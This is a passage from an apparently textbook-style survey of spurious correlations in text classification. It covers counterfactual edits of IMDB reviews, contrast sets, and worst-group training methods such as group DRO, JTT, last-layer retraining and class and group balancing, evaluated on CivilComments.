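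All of these tests require someone to name the suspicious word in advance. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, avoided this by paying people to rewrite reviews. They excluded the longest 20% of the IMDB reviews and drew 2,500 from the rest, half positive and half negative. Workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, had to reverse the sentiment of each review, keep it coherent and change nothing unnecessarily. Two workers edited each review, and each earned 65 cents for about five minutes' work.

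Kaushik and colleagues read every edit, rejected about 2%, and picked one at random for each review. No edit was acceptable for 60 reviews. This left 2,440 pairs, split into 1,707 for training, 245 for validation and 488 for testing. Later work such as *PairCFR* (2024), which trains classifiers on the pairs, uses the same split.

The edits remove spurious correlations because editors leave the correlated words unchanged. In the original reviews, "romantic" is correlated with positive sentiment, and "horror", "script" and "minutes" with negative sentiment. If an editor turns a negative review of a horror film into a positive one, "horror" stays and now appears under both labels. Across all pairs, a word that nobody edits is equally common in positive and negative reviews, so it no longer predicts sentiment. Each pair also contains one majority example and one minority example for every such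 word, without anyone having to list the words or label the groups.

Kaushik and colleagues trained several classifiers on the 1,707 original reviews alone, and then on the originals and their edited copies together:

| Classifier | Originals only: accuracy on originals | Originals only: accuracy on edits | Both: accuracy on originals | Both: accuracy on edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine (linear, word counts) | 80.0% | 51.0% | 83.7% | 87.3% |
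| Naive Bayes (word counts) | 74.9% | 47.3% | 86.1% | 91.2% |
| Bi-LSTM (small neural network) | 79.3% | 55.7% | 81.5% | 92.0% |
| ELMo-LSTM (pretrained) | 81.9% | 66.7% | 85.0% | 92.0% |
| BERT (pretrained) | 87.4% | 82.2% | 88.5% | 95.1% |

The word-count classifiers did no better than chance on the edited reviews, while BERT's accuracy fell by only about five points. Trained on 19,000 original reviews, BERT reached 93.2% on the originals and 88.3% on the edited ones. More data of the same kind therefore raised both figures but hardly narrowed the gap.

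Spurious words account for only part of the lost accuracy. One editor turned praise into sarcasm by putting "deep" and "realistic" in quotation marks and adding "(who are they kidding?)". A classifier that counts words will get this wrong, whatever it has learned about "romantic", because the words of praise are still there. Kaushik and colleagues ran a better test of the rest of the text. They deleted the passages that editors had changed, trained classifiers on what remained and tested them on complete original reviews. The two word-count classifiers and the Bi-LSTM scored 58% to 60%, and BERT scored 49%. The text that people regard as irrelevant to the sentiment therefore does predict it, but far more weakly than a marker that is right 90% of the time.

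The instruction to avoid unnecessary changes also leaves much to the editor's judgment. When two people edited the same review, the places they changed overlapped by only 25.5% on average, and by 16.2% in the longest reviews. Some editors changed "3 stars out of 10" to "8 stars out of 10", treating the rating as part of the sentiment. The edited reviews therefore can't replace Bansal and Sharma's test, where the rating is the suspected spurious feature.

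### Contrast sets

Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, had researchers rather than crowd workers do the editing, and intended the results only for testing. A contrast set is a test example plus one or more slightly altered versions, which usually have a different correct label. The alterations should preserve any accidental cues in the original. Editors should also not look at a model's predictions while they work, since they might then tailor the test to that model's weaknesses.

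For IMDB, three annotators spent about 70 hours making new edits to Kaushik and colleagues' 488 test reviews and 100 of their validation reviews. In both the original and edited versions of one review, the reviewer had high hopes for a film despite "a bad review in the paper". The original ends with "I felt quite sick by the end", and the edited version ends with "I felt quite happy by the end".

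BERT's accuracy was 93.8% on the original reviews and 84.2% on the edited ones. Gardner and colleagues trained it in the same way as Kaushik and colleagues, who found a drop of about five points on crowd-edited reviews, so the experts' edits seem to have been harder for BERT. When the researchers tested one another on at least 100 pairs, they did almost as well on the edits (93.9%) as on the originals (94.3%).

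BERT's consistency, the share of contrast sets in which it got every version right, was 77.8%. This is about as low as consistency could be given its two accuracies, so BERT almost never got both versions of a review wrong. In nearly all of the remaining 22% of pairs, it got one version right and the other wrong. Since the two versions have opposite labels, BERT must have given both the same answer, even though the rewrite reversed the sentiment for human readers.

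This doesn't identify what BERT was relying on. A model that passes may still be relying on something the editors didn't think to test, so Gardner and colleagues claim only that contrast sets can reveal a fault.

### Why training on edits helps less than expected

If edited reviews break spurious correlations, classifiers trained on them should also work better on other kinds of text. Kaushik and colleagues found some support for this when they compared BERT trained on a mix of 3,400 original and edited reviews with BERT trained on 3,400 original reviews. The mix gave higher accuracy on Amazon product reviews (85.1% versus 80.0%), Yelp reviews (89.4% versus 85.3%) and tweets (82.9% versus 79.3%).

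Joshi and He (2021) explain why such gains can fail to appear in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*. An editor can reverse a review's label by changing only some of the genuine evidence, and the evidence left unchanged then looks as uninformative as a spurious word. If editors of film reviews always swapped the adjectives, "I left after twenty minutes" would appear equally often under both labels, and a classifier would learn to ignore it.

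They make this precise with a linear classifier whose inputs are normally distributed. Some inputs are robust, meaning that their relation to the label never changes, and the others are spurious. If the edits move every robust input to its average value for the opposite label, the trained classifier gives the spurious inputs a weight of exactly zero. If the edits move only some of the robust inputs, the classifier stops using the others too. Let s be the edited inputs' share of the total robust signal (the squared length of their mean vector, when that of all the robust inputs is 1). With unit variances and a spurious signal as strong as the robust one, training on the edits gives a larger error than training without them whenever

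s < (1 + √13)/6 ≈ 0.767.

So editing more than half of the real evidence can still do more harm than good.

Their experiments used other tasks, chiefly SNLI, in which a model judges whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. RoBERTa trained only on edits that inserted words was 79.3% accurate on new insertion edits, compared with 74.9% when trained on the same number of ordinary examples. But on edits that changed a negation, it scored 55.0%, compared with 69.3% when trained on ordinary examples. In the full mix of edits, editors often produced a contradiction by adding a word like "not", which strengthened the existing link between negation and the "contradiction" label. Training on that mix lowered accuracy from 57.5% to 49.6% on examples where the link misleads.

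Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020) had already reached a similar conclusion in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*. They found that edited examples helped, but no more than the same number of new, unedited ones.

None of this directly refutes the gains on film reviews. Sentiment may be easier, because a worker who reverses a whole review has to change many kinds of evidence. But Joshi and He found that edits helped on SNLI only with fewer than about 2,000 training examples. Kaushik and colleagues' comparison used just 3,400 reviews, so the advantage could well shrink with more data.

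### Natural and injected correlations

Injecting a marker lets the experimenter control how often it appears, how strongly it correlates with the label and how many minority examples there are. But the marker is also unusually easy to remove. A search-and-replace removes every "Treated" completely, while deleting "Spielberg" from a review can still leave "the director of Jaws", which also identifies him. A method that works on the marker may therefore fail on the name.

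Natural correlations are the ones that matter in practice, but nobody controls their strength, there may be too few minority examples for a reliable score, and people have to judge which part of the link between a word and the label is real. The classifier may not even use these correlations, as Ravuru and Srivastava's test of BERT on IMDB suggested. A debiasing method then has little to fix, so an unchanged score would not be evidence against it.

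Two of the tests combine artificial and natural elements. Bansal and Sharma's marker is an artificial word, but it correlates with sentiment about as strongly as the ratings written in real reviews do. Eshuijs and colleagues used real names but set the correlation themselves, so their test is better suited to studying how a model processes a shortcut than to estimating how common such shortcuts are.

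The score depends heavily on the test. After standard training, BERT correctly classified about 6% of Bansal and Sharma's negative IMDB reviews with the marker, but 84.2% of Gardner and colleagues' edited IMDB reviews.

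## The case for training on the worst group

Standard training counts every comment equally, so small groups have little influence on the result. People who favor training on the worst group see this as a fault in the objective. They argue that if a moderation system does most of its harm to the group it serves worst, training should minimize that group's loss rather than the average loss.

Sagawa and colleagues give a further reason, separate from fairness, which is that nobody knows the mix of groups in future data. A classifier's accuracy on any mixture of groups is a weighted average of its accuracies on the separate groups, so it can't be lower than the worst of them. Raising the lowest group accuracy therefore raises the minimum accuracy for every possible mixture. The invented classifier with an average accuracy of 93.2% got only half of the harmless comments with an identity term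 right, so on a forum where most comments are friendly talk among gay users, it would be right on little more than half. The guaranteed minimum holds when the proportions of the groups change, but not when the comments within a group change, for example through new slang.

### Group DRO

Group distributionally robust optimization, or group DRO, is the best-known method of this kind. It looks for the parameters θ that solve

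min over θ of max over g of (1/n_g) · Σ loss(f(xᵢ), yᵢ),

where the sum runs over the n_g training examples in group g. The expression after "max" is the group's average loss, so a group of 1,000 comments counts as much as a group of 100,000.

One could train at each step on whichever group currently has the highest loss. An earlier algorithm worked roughly like this, and Sagawa and colleagues found it unstable in some settings. Their own algorithm shifts attention gradually. It keeps a weight q_g for each group, and the weights always add up to 1. In the batch form that Park and colleagues use, each training step has three parts:

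1. Compute the average loss L_g of each group.
2. Multiply each weight q_g by exp(η · L_g), then rescale all the weights so that they add up to 1.
3. Change the parameters slightly to reduce the weighted loss Σ q_g · L_g.

The step size η controls how fast the weights react. Here are two steps with invented losses and η = 1:

| Group | Starting weight | First loss | New weight | Second loss | New weight |
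|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-toxic, no identity term | 0.250 | 0.10 | 0.167 | 0.15 | 0.117 |
| Toxic, no identity term | 0.250 | 0.60 | 0.276 | 0.70 | 0.333 |
| Non-toxic, identity term | 0.250 | 0.90 | 0.372 | 0.60 | 0.407 |
| Toxic, identity term | 0.250 | 0.20 | 0.185 | 0.25 | 0.143 |

In the first step, the weight for harmless comments with an identity term becomes 0.25 × e^0.9 = 0.615. Dividing this by 1.652, the sum of the four groups' products, gives a normalized weight of 0.372. The parameters then change mostly in this group's favor, and its loss falls to 0.60. In the second step, toxic comments without a term have the highest loss, but harmless comments with a term still have the largest weight, because each weight depends on the sum of the group's losses so far. If the toxic group's loss stays the highest, its weight will eventually become the largest. In the invented collection,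 standard training would have given these two groups fixed weights of 0.10 and 0.06.

With the usual step size of 0.01, the third group's weight would have risen only from 0.250 to 0.251 in the first step. But one pass through the CivilComments training data takes about 16,800 steps at 16 comments per step.

Sagawa and colleagues proved that the algorithm approaches the best possible worst-group loss when the loss is convex, meaning that any local minimum is also a global minimum. After T steps the remaining gap is at most proportional to 1/√T, so halving the bound takes four times as many steps. The loss of a neural network isn't convex, so the proof doesn't cover BERT.

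Convexity also affects whether the group weights need to change during training. With a convex loss, some fixed set of group weights leads to the same solution as group DRO, though finding those weights is as hard as solving the original problem. With a non-convex loss, such weights may not exist. Sagawa and colleagues construct a two-example case where group DRO reaches a worst loss of 0.6, while every choice of fixed weights ends at 1.0. They saw something similar on MultiNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs in which negation words are a shortcut for "contradiction". Weighting each group by the inverse of its size gave a worst-group accuracy of 64.8%, compared with 66.4% for standard training and 77.7% for group DRO.

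### Why group DRO needs strong regularization

A large network can often fit every training example. Its training loss is then close to zero even in the worst group, so group DRO has almost no loss left to reduce. On CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs in which few of the blond people are men, networks trained with and without group DRO both classified at least 99.9% of the worst group's training photographs correctly. On new photographs, both had a worst-group accuracy of 41.1%.

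The remedy is regularization, which limits how closely a model can fit its training data. For CelebA, Sagawa and colleagues penalized the squared size of the network's weights a thousand times more strongly than usual. Worst-group accuracy rose to 86.7% with group DRO and fell slightly to 37.8% with standard training. When a network can't fit every example, the training objective determines which errors it makes. With standard training, the network misclassified most of the blond men, getting only 40.4% of them right even in the training data.

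The penalty didn't help BERT on MultiNLI, but stopping early did. Group DRO beat standard training on the worst group by less than a point after 20 passes through the data (66.4% versus 65.7%), but by almost 12 points after three passes (77.7% versus 66.0%). BERT classifiers for CivilComments usually train for three to five passes, so early stopping regularizes them by default.

Accuracy also drops more from training to test data in small groups. With the penalty, the drop on the waterbird photographs was 15.4 points for the smallest group and 1.0 for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore tried adding C/√n_g to each group's loss, where n_g is the number of training examples in the group and C is a constant the developer chooses. The smallest waterbird group has 56 training examples and the largest has 3,498, so the addition is about eight times as large for the smallest. It raised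 worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% and lowered average accuracy by about three points.

### The first results on CivilComments

Group DRO can't train on the 16 overlapping groups in WILDS, so in *Just Train Twice* (2021), Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues trained BERT on the coarse version with four groups and scored it on all 16. They did not use the C/√n_g adjustment. Standard training reached 92.6% average accuracy and 57.4% worst-group accuracy, while group DRO reached 88.9% and 69.9%.

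Group DRO's loss of 3.7 points of average accuracy means about 4,950 more errors on the 133,782 test comments. Standard training had done worst on the 1,260 toxic test comments that mention Christians. Group DRO must have caught at least 157 more of these, and it probably caught more abuse of other groups too, so the additional errors were almost certainly harmless comments wrongly flagged as toxic. Group DRO minimizes the loss on whichever group has the highest loss, which here was a set of abusive comments rather than a group of badly treated people. Someone who wants moderation to stop silencing minorities might not have chosen this trade.

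Training on coarse groups while scoring on fine ones may lower worst-group accuracy only slightly. In a test on CelebA, Sagawa and colleagues replaced the attribute "male" with "wearing lipstick" and added four irrelevant attributes, which gave 64 groups. Worst-group accuracy on the original four groups was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% when training on the correct groups and 37.8% with standard training.

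Ignoring groups altogether works less well. Liu and colleagues also tried a method that minimizes the average loss over the hardest examples, whatever group they come from, and it reached a worst-group accuracy of only 60.5% on CivilComments. Hard examples come from many groups, and some are hard for reasons unrelated to any spurious correlation.

### Getting by with fewer group labels

For group DRO, somebody has to record the identities mentioned in every training comment. Just Train Twice, or JTT, needs group labels only for the validation data. It works as follows:

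1. Train a first model in the standard way, but only briefly.
2. Collect the training examples that it misclassifies, called the error set.
3. Train a second model on data in which each example from the error set appears λ times and every other example appears once.

A briefly trained model tends to learn the easy shortcut first, so its errors should come mostly from the minority groups. In the waterbird photographs, waterbirds on land were about 16 times as common among the model's errors as in the training data. Swapping each misclassified example for another from the same group lowered worst-group accuracy by 0.7 points, so the method's success depends mainly on how many examples from each group get extra weight rather than on which ones are chosen.

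On CivilComments, JTT had an average accuracy of 91.1% and a worst-group accuracy of 69.3%. It nearly matched group DRO on the worst group and beat it by two points in average accuracy, without using group labels for training. But its error set suggests that JTT was mostly upweighting toxic comments in general, rather than the specific groups it was meant to find. The error set contained 96.9% of the toxic training comments that mention Christians, and these were 8.58 times as common there as in the training data. Those figures imply that the error set held about 11.3% of all training comments, the same as the share that are toxic. Toxic comments were overrepresented about 8.5 times for every identity, from 8.48 for men to 8.58 for Muslims, while harmless comments were almost absent.

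The first model evidently classified nearly every comment as non-toxic, so its errors were the toxic comments. Liu and colleagues gave these errors six times the weight (λ = 6), which raises the toxic share of the training data from 11% to about 43%. JTT therefore did almost the same thing as balancing the two labels, and Liu and colleagues note that simple label balancing matches group DRO on this dataset. JTT's worst-group accuracy of 69.3% is thus weak evidence that it finds comments on which an identity term misleads the classifier.

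JTT also depends on group labels more than its description suggests. Developers must choose the length of the first training run, λ and other settings, and Liu and colleagues chose them by worst-group accuracy on the validation data. When they chose by average accuracy instead, JTT's worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 62.5% on the waterbird photographs and from 81.1% to 40.6% on CelebA. But a small number of labelled examples can be enough, such as 993 validation photographs on CelebA.

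Developers who already have some group labels can use them for more than choosing settings. In *Spread Spurious Attribute*, Nam, Kim and colleagues (2022) train a separate model to predict the attribute, which for CivilComments would be whether a comment mentions an identity. This model learns from the labelled validation examples and from its own confident predictions on unlabelled training examples. Its predictions become confident for the large groups first, so a single confidence threshold would fill its training data with majority examples. The method instead sets a separate threshold for each group to include about the same number of examples from each. Group DRO then uses the predicted attributes in place of the missing labels.

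The method used attribute labels for between 0.6% and 1.5% of the examples, depending on the dataset, and performed about as well as group DRO with labels for all of them. On CivilComments, its average accuracy was 88.2% and its worst-group accuracy was 69.9%, with a standard deviation of 2.0 points between runs. It is unsurprising that predicted labels work there, since a model can usually tell from the text whether a comment mentions an identity.

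### Retraining only the last layer

The earlier layers of a neural network classifier turn the text into a list of numbers, called features, and the last layer multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. A two-label classifier built on BERT has 768 features, and its last layer holds about 1,500 of the model's roughly 110 million parameters.

*Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) proposed deep feature reweighting (DFR), which first trains the whole network in the standard way. It then freezes the features and retrains only the last layer on held-out data with equally many examples from each group. DFR needs group labels for the held-out data but not for the main training set.

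Suppose a network has just two features, one for insults and one for identity terms, and calls a comment toxic when

2 × insult + 1.5 × identity − 1

is above zero. A harmless comment with an insult value of 0.2 and an identity value of 1 scores 0.9, so the network flags it. In group-balanced data the identity feature no longer predicts the label, and retraining might change the weights to 3 and 0.1. The same comment then scores −0.3 and passes. The network still detects the identity term, but the term barely affects the decision.

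On the version of CivilComments that keeps only comments mentioning an identity, Park and colleagues report a worst-group accuracy of 63.7% for standard training, 69.6% for DFR and 70.6% for group DRO. DFR retrains only the last layer, yet it achieved 5.9 of the 6.9 points that group DRO gained by retraining the whole model. DFR also had a higher average accuracy, at 83.3% compared with 81.8% for group DRO.

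The held-out data seem to be essential. A variant of DFR that uses balanced examples from the training set instead reached a worst-group accuracy of 58.0% on the full WILDS version, no better than standard training. The network has already fitted those comments, so its features probably make them look easier than new ones. When only training data are available, one part can be used to train the features and another to retrain the classifier. Nguyen (2022), in *Improved Group Robustness via Classifier Retraining on Independent Splits*, found that this compared well with both group DRO and JTT. Nguyen also notes that group DRO can overfit small groups.

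Since retraining the last layer recovers most of the gain, group DRO may do little to improve the rest of the network. Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) tested this in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*. They took networks trained in different ways, retrained the last layer of each on data without the spurious correlation, and measured worst-group accuracy again. The features from standard training were about as good as those from group DRO, so most of group DRO's advantage had come from a last layer that weighted the features better.

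A network trained in the standard way has apparently already learned much of what it needs, but combines it badly. This weakens one argument for worst-group training, that a better objective makes the network learn what toxicity is. Developers don't have to build the worst-group objective into the long and expensive part of training, or label a quarter of a million comments for it. The goal is still the same, since choosing the last layer's weights on group-balanced data also prioritizes the small groups.

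DFR leaves the identity information in the features, so anyone who later fits a new last layer on ordinary data can bring the shortcut back. It also can only reweight existing features. Park and colleagues point out that it fails if the model never learned the relevant features during standard training, for example because a minority group was missing from the data.

### Methods from 2025 and 2026

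Park and colleagues try to change the features after all. Their method, SCER, adds a penalty to the group DRO loss. For each group it computes the mean of the feature vectors. The difference between two groups with the same label but different identities gives a "spurious direction", and the difference between toxic and non-toxic comments about the same identity gives a "core direction". The full loss is

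group DRO loss + λ₁ · S − λ₂ · C,

where S measures how strongly the last layer's weights respond to the spurious direction, and C how strongly they respond to the core direction. Because the means depend on the features, training can reduce S by moving the groups closer together and not only by changing the last layer.

A theorem motivates the penalty. If the features in each group follow normal distributions with the same spread, and the minority groups are almost absent from training, then the worst-group error is typically

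Φ(S/2 − C/2),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. With S = 1 and C = 2, the error is Φ(−0.5), or 31%. Removing the spurious part entirely lowers it to Φ(−1), or 16%. CivilComments is far from the theorem's extreme case, since harmless comments that mention an identity make up a third of its training data.

SCER needs group labels for both training and validation. On the identity-only version of CivilComments, its average accuracy was 81.7%. Its worst-group accuracy was 74.0%, the best of the 20 methods compared and 3.4 points above group DRO. The lead over the next methods is small. Simple resampling reached 73.3%, and the standard deviation of SCER's score over three runs was 1.0 point. With four groups instead of 16, SCER scored 82.9%, compared with 80.4% for the carefully stopped version of group DRO that Izmailov and colleagues used. These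 are final accuracies, so we can't tell from them whether the features improved or only the weights on them.

Jo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise*, leave the objective alone and compute a weight for each training example in advance. Optimal transport is the mathematics of turning one distribution into another by moving weight between points as cheaply as possible. Their method, POTER, has four steps:

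1. Build a reference set from validation examples in the minority groups. For CivilComments these are harmless comments that mention an identity and toxic comments that don't.
2. Find the cheapest way to move the training examples' weight onto the reference set. The cost of a move is the squared distance between two comments' BERT features, and weight can only move between comments with the same label.
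3. For each training example i, compute a number f_i, which measures how much the total cost would rise if that example had slightly more weight.
4. Give the example a weight proportional to exp(−f_i/τ), where τ controls how unequal the weights are, and train once in the usual way.

With τ = 1, three examples with f-values of −1, 0 and 1 would get 67%, 24% and 9% of the weight. Jo and colleagues then rescale the weights so that each label has half the total, and they cap the largest weights.

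Favoring training examples that lie close to the reference set is simpler than POTER, but it did much worse on the waterbird photographs, with a worst-group accuracy of 76.7% compared with 90.9% for POTER. Many similar training examples can all be close to the same few reference examples. In optimal transport, they have to share the reference examples' limited weight.

Jo and colleagues also collected scores for other methods on the 16 WILDS groups:

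| Method | Group labels needed for | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | neither | 92.1% | 58.6% |
| DFR, training-set variant | training and validation | 92.0% | 58.0% |
| Group DRO | training and validation | 89.9% | 69.0% |
| JTT | validation | 91.1% | 69.3% |
| Spread Spurious Attribute | validation | 88.2% | 69.9% |
| POTER | validation | 89.9% | 71.0% |
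| LEIA | validation | 90.9% | 72.9% |

Most of these figures come from the methods' original papers, whose training setups differ, so a gap of a point or two means little. The table excludes SCER's 74.0% because that figure comes from the identity-only version.

LEIA, a method from early 2026, has the highest worst-group accuracy in the table and loses only about a point of average accuracy. It looks for the directions in feature space along which a standard model's errors concentrate, then adds a small correction to the model's output scores, leaving the features unchanged. This fits the finding of Izmailov and colleagues and suggests that, four years later, a good score on CivilComments still does not require better features than standard training produces.

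### Wrong labels and unknown groups

A high loss can mean that the model relied on a misleading shortcut or that the label is wrong, and Group DRO increases the group's weight in either case. If raters often mislabel comments about one identity, that group's loss stays high regardless of what the model learns, and its weight keeps growing. JTT has a similar problem, because correctly classified comments with wrong labels end up in the error set.

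Jo and colleagues tested this by randomly flipping labels in the CivilComments training data. With 30% of labels flipped, group DRO's worst-group accuracy fell from 69.0% to 50.1%, while POTER's fell from 71.0% to 63.1%. With these noisy labels, POTER had no advantage over AFR, an older method whose accuracy fell only from 66.2% to 63.3%. AFR retrains the last layer with extra weight on high-loss examples and gives both labels equal total weight. Jo and colleagues attribute AFR's result to this label balancing, since toxic comments are scarce in all eight identities, which is the main imbalance among the 16 groups.

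Random label flips are cruder than real disagreement between raters. But many raters disagreed about comments near the 50% cut-off, so training on the comments with the highest losses is likely to put extra weight on some whose labels are close to arbitrary.

All the debiasing methods in the table also need someone to name the groups beforehand, if only to choose settings. Jo and colleagues did run POTER on the waterbird photographs without any group labels, using the whole validation set as the reference and average accuracy to choose the settings. Worst-group accuracy fell only from 90.9% to 89.3%. But the makers of that validation set had already used knowledge of the groups to split each kind of bird evenly between land and water. A random sample of comments from a news site has no such balance, and developers who don't know which words mislead their classifier would first have to find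 them, perhaps with automated word discovery.

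## The case that balancing the data is enough

Group DRO, JTT and POTER all work by giving rare comments more influence on training. Some researchers think little else matters on these benchmarks. In their view, much of what papers call spurious correlation is imbalance. CivilComments has few toxic comments, and some combinations of label and identity are much rarer than others. A developer can correct the imbalance by discarding common examples or sampling rare ones more often, and otherwise train in the standard way.

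Idrissi and colleagues tested this view with four simple baselines:

- Class subsampling discards random examples from the larger class until both classes are the same size.
- Group subsampling shrinks every group to the size of the smallest one.
- Class reweighting keeps all the data but draws examples so that each class has, on average, an equal share of every training batch.
- Group reweighting does the same for groups.

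Subsampling happens once, before training, so the classifier never sees the discarded comments. The class baselines need only toxicity labels for training, while the group baselines also need group labels. None of the four baselines has more settings to tune than standard training.

### How the two imbalances are entangled

The table shows how subsampling changes the coarse version of CivilComments, which has four groups. The counts for harmless comments after class subsampling are expected values because the method discards those comments at random.

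| Group | All training data | After class subsampling | After group subsampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-toxic, no identity | 148,186 (55%) | 18,958 (31%) | 12,731 (25%) |
| Non-toxic, identity | 90,337 (34%) | 11,557 (19%) | 12,731 (25%) |
| Toxic, identity | 17,784 (7%) | 17,784 (29%) | 12,731 (25%) |
| Toxic, no identity | 12,731 (5%) | 12,731 (21%) | 12,731 (25%) |
| Total | 269,038 | 61,030 | 50,924 |

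Class subsampling ignores identity, but it makes the groups much closer in size. The largest group is almost 12 times the size of the smallest in the full data, and only 1.6 times after subsampling. The two smallest groups are both toxic, so they benefit from anything that helps the toxic class. A method can therefore raise worst-group accuracy on CivilComments without addressing identity terms.

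Balancing the classes doesn't remove the correlation between mentioning an identity and toxicity. In the full data, the odds that a comment is toxic are 2.3 times as high if it mentions an identity. Class subsampling leaves that ratio unchanged, and afterward 61% of the comments that mention an identity are toxic, compared with 40% of the others. Group subsampling makes both figures 50%, so mentioning an identity no longer predicts the label.

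Even group subsampling leaves correlations between particular identities and toxicity, because the coarse version treats all eight identities as one. If the training data have the same toxic shares as the test data, about 35% of the remaining comments that mention Christians are toxic, compared with about 70% of those that mention Black people.

### Scores and training time

Idrissi and colleagues compared the baselines with standard training, JTT and group DRO on CivilComments, MultiNLI and two photograph datasets, CelebA and Waterbirds. For each method and dataset, they tried 50 random combinations of settings, ran each combination five times, and chose the combination with the highest worst-group accuracy on validation data.

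| Method | Group labels for training | Worst group, CivilComments | Worst group, mean of four datasets | Minutes per pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | no | 61.3% | 73.5% | 39 |
| Class subsampling | no | 51.2% | 69.6% | 19 |
| Class reweighting | no | 67.5% | 76.2% | 39 |
| JTT | no | 67.8% | 74.1% | 74 |
| Group subsampling | yes | 71.8% | 78.8% | 5 |
| Group reweighting | yes | 72.0% | 78.4% | 33 |
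| Group DRO | yes | 69.9% | 80.5% | 39 |

On CivilComments, the two group baselines scored about two points above group DRO, though the differences among the three were not statistically significant. Class reweighting matched JTT, as one would expect if JTT mostly upweights toxic comments. Class reweighting, which needs no identity labels in training, also achieved 6.2 of the 10.7 points that group reweighting gained over standard training.

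Group subsampling trains much faster than group DRO or JTT. Summarized across all four datasets, one pass through its data took 5 minutes, compared with 39 for group DRO and 74 for JTT. Much of this difference comes from having less data to process. On CivilComments, the best runs of all seven methods stopped after roughly three or four passes, so group subsampling didn't need many extra passes to make up for its smaller dataset.

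Koh and colleagues had already seen signs of this in the first WILDS experiments. Drawing toxic and non-toxic comments equally often, with no identity information, raised worst-group accuracy to 69.2% and lowered average accuracy by 2.4 points, to 89.8%. Group DRO with the two labels as its only groups did no better. They also tried CORAL and IRM, which add penalties meant to make a model behave consistently across groups. Both performed much like the plain reweighting they were built on, and for each, the weakest penalty tried worked best in tuning.

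### When class balancing helps and when it hurts

Class reweighting was sensitive to its settings. On CivilComments, its five best combinations of settings had worst-group accuracies ranging from 52.6% to 68.3%, while the five best for group reweighting were all between 71.4% and 72.0%.

LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024), in *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, traced a large part of this instability to the length of training. They fine-tuned BERT on CivilComments for 20 passes without stopping early. They tried class subsampling and two forms of class reweighting, one that draws toxic comments more often and one that multiplies their loss. With either form of reweighting, worst-group accuracy eventually fell to about what it was without balancing.

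LaBonte and colleagues attribute the collapse to overfitting on the minority group within the smaller class, which here means toxic comments that mention no identity. When training draws equally from both classes, BERT sees each toxic comment about 88 times in 20 passes and each harmless comment about 11 times. With that much repetition, it can memorize the toxic comments instead of learning what makes them toxic. Stopping training early seems to prevent the collapse, but this requires knowing when to stop.

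Subsampling avoids this repetition. Idrissi and colleagues found the same contrast when they balanced groups rather than classes. When they chose only among weakly regularized models trained without early stopping, group reweighting lost an average of 12.0 points across the datasets, while group subsampling lost only 1.5. Theory predicts such a difference for linear classifiers that can separate the classes perfectly. If training runs long enough without regularization, logistic regression ends at the boundary with the widest margin, whatever positive weights the examples have, although removing examples can move that boundary.

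When training stops early, reweighting works partly as subsampling. The best group-reweighting run on CivilComments lasted three passes. If each pass draws as many comments as the dataset contains, the classifier has trained about 16 times on each toxic comment that mentions no identity, but has never trained on about a quarter of the harmless comments that mention none.

Subsampling has its own weakness when the larger class contains a small minority group. In the Waterbirds training data, the larger class is landbirds, and only 184 of them appear against water. Subsampling to balance the classes leaves about 56 of those photographs, and worst-group accuracy falls. In CelebA, the scarce group, blond men, is in the smaller class, so subsampling keeps all 1,387 of them and raises their share of the data. LaBonte and colleagues found that subsampling helped on CelebA.

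In experiments by Idrissi and colleagues, class subsampling scored only 51.2% on CivilComments, ten points below standard training, even though the dataset's smallest group belongs to the smaller class, as CelebA's does. They suggest that subsampling may discard too many examples from the worst group. This is plausible for landbirds on water, but it leaves the low score on CivilComments largely unexplained, because subsampling there keeps every toxic comment and more than 11,000 harmless comments that mention an identity.

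LaBonte and colleagues propose a compromise, mixture balancing, which has two steps:

1. Discard random examples from the larger class until it is, say, three times the size of the smaller one.
2. Train on what remains, drawing both classes equally often.

At a ratio of 3:1, mixture balancing keeps 30,515 toxic and about 91,500 harmless comments from CivilComments. The classifier trains on three times as many different harmless comments as with full subsampling, and it repeats each toxic comment less often than with ordinary reweighting. Mixture balancing reached a worst-group accuracy of 77.6%, averaged over three runs, and beat subsampling and the two forms of reweighting. Drawing the classes in unequal proportions from the full dataset worked less well because it corrected only part of the imbalance.

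The 77.6% was measured on four groups and probably isn't comparable with the 72.0% for group reweighting, which seems to have been measured on the 16 WILDS groups. LaBonte and colleagues list the earlier paper among those that use four groups, but its 69.9% for group DRO matches the score Liu and colleagues obtained on the 16. A carefully stopped version of group DRO has scored about 80% on four groups.

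### Unequal spread within a class

Equal numbers of toxic and harmless comments don't guarantee equal accuracy on the groups within each class. LaBonte and colleagues looked for a remaining difference in the network's features. For each group they calculated the covariance matrix of the features, which describes how widely the group's examples spread in every direction. Its largest eigenvalue, λ₁, is the variance in the direction of greatest spread. They then compared the two groups within each class:

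ρ = λ₁(minority group) / λ₁(majority group)

A value above 1 means the minority group is more spread out, which could raise its error rate. Suppose, for example, that two groups of harmless comments have normally distributed scores, both averaging two points below the threshold for "toxic". If the standard deviation is 1 in the majority group and 2 in the minority group, the classifier wrongly flags 2.3% of the majority group and 15.9% of the minority group.

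The ratio was at least 1 for every class in every run on the four datasets, except in one CelebA run. LaBonte and colleagues call this spectral imbalance. In all three CivilComments runs, the class with the larger ratio also had the larger accuracy gap between its groups. With only two classes, this is at most suggestive. LaBonte and colleagues had balanced only the classes, so the extra spread might shrink if the groups were balanced too.

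### Balance in the last layer

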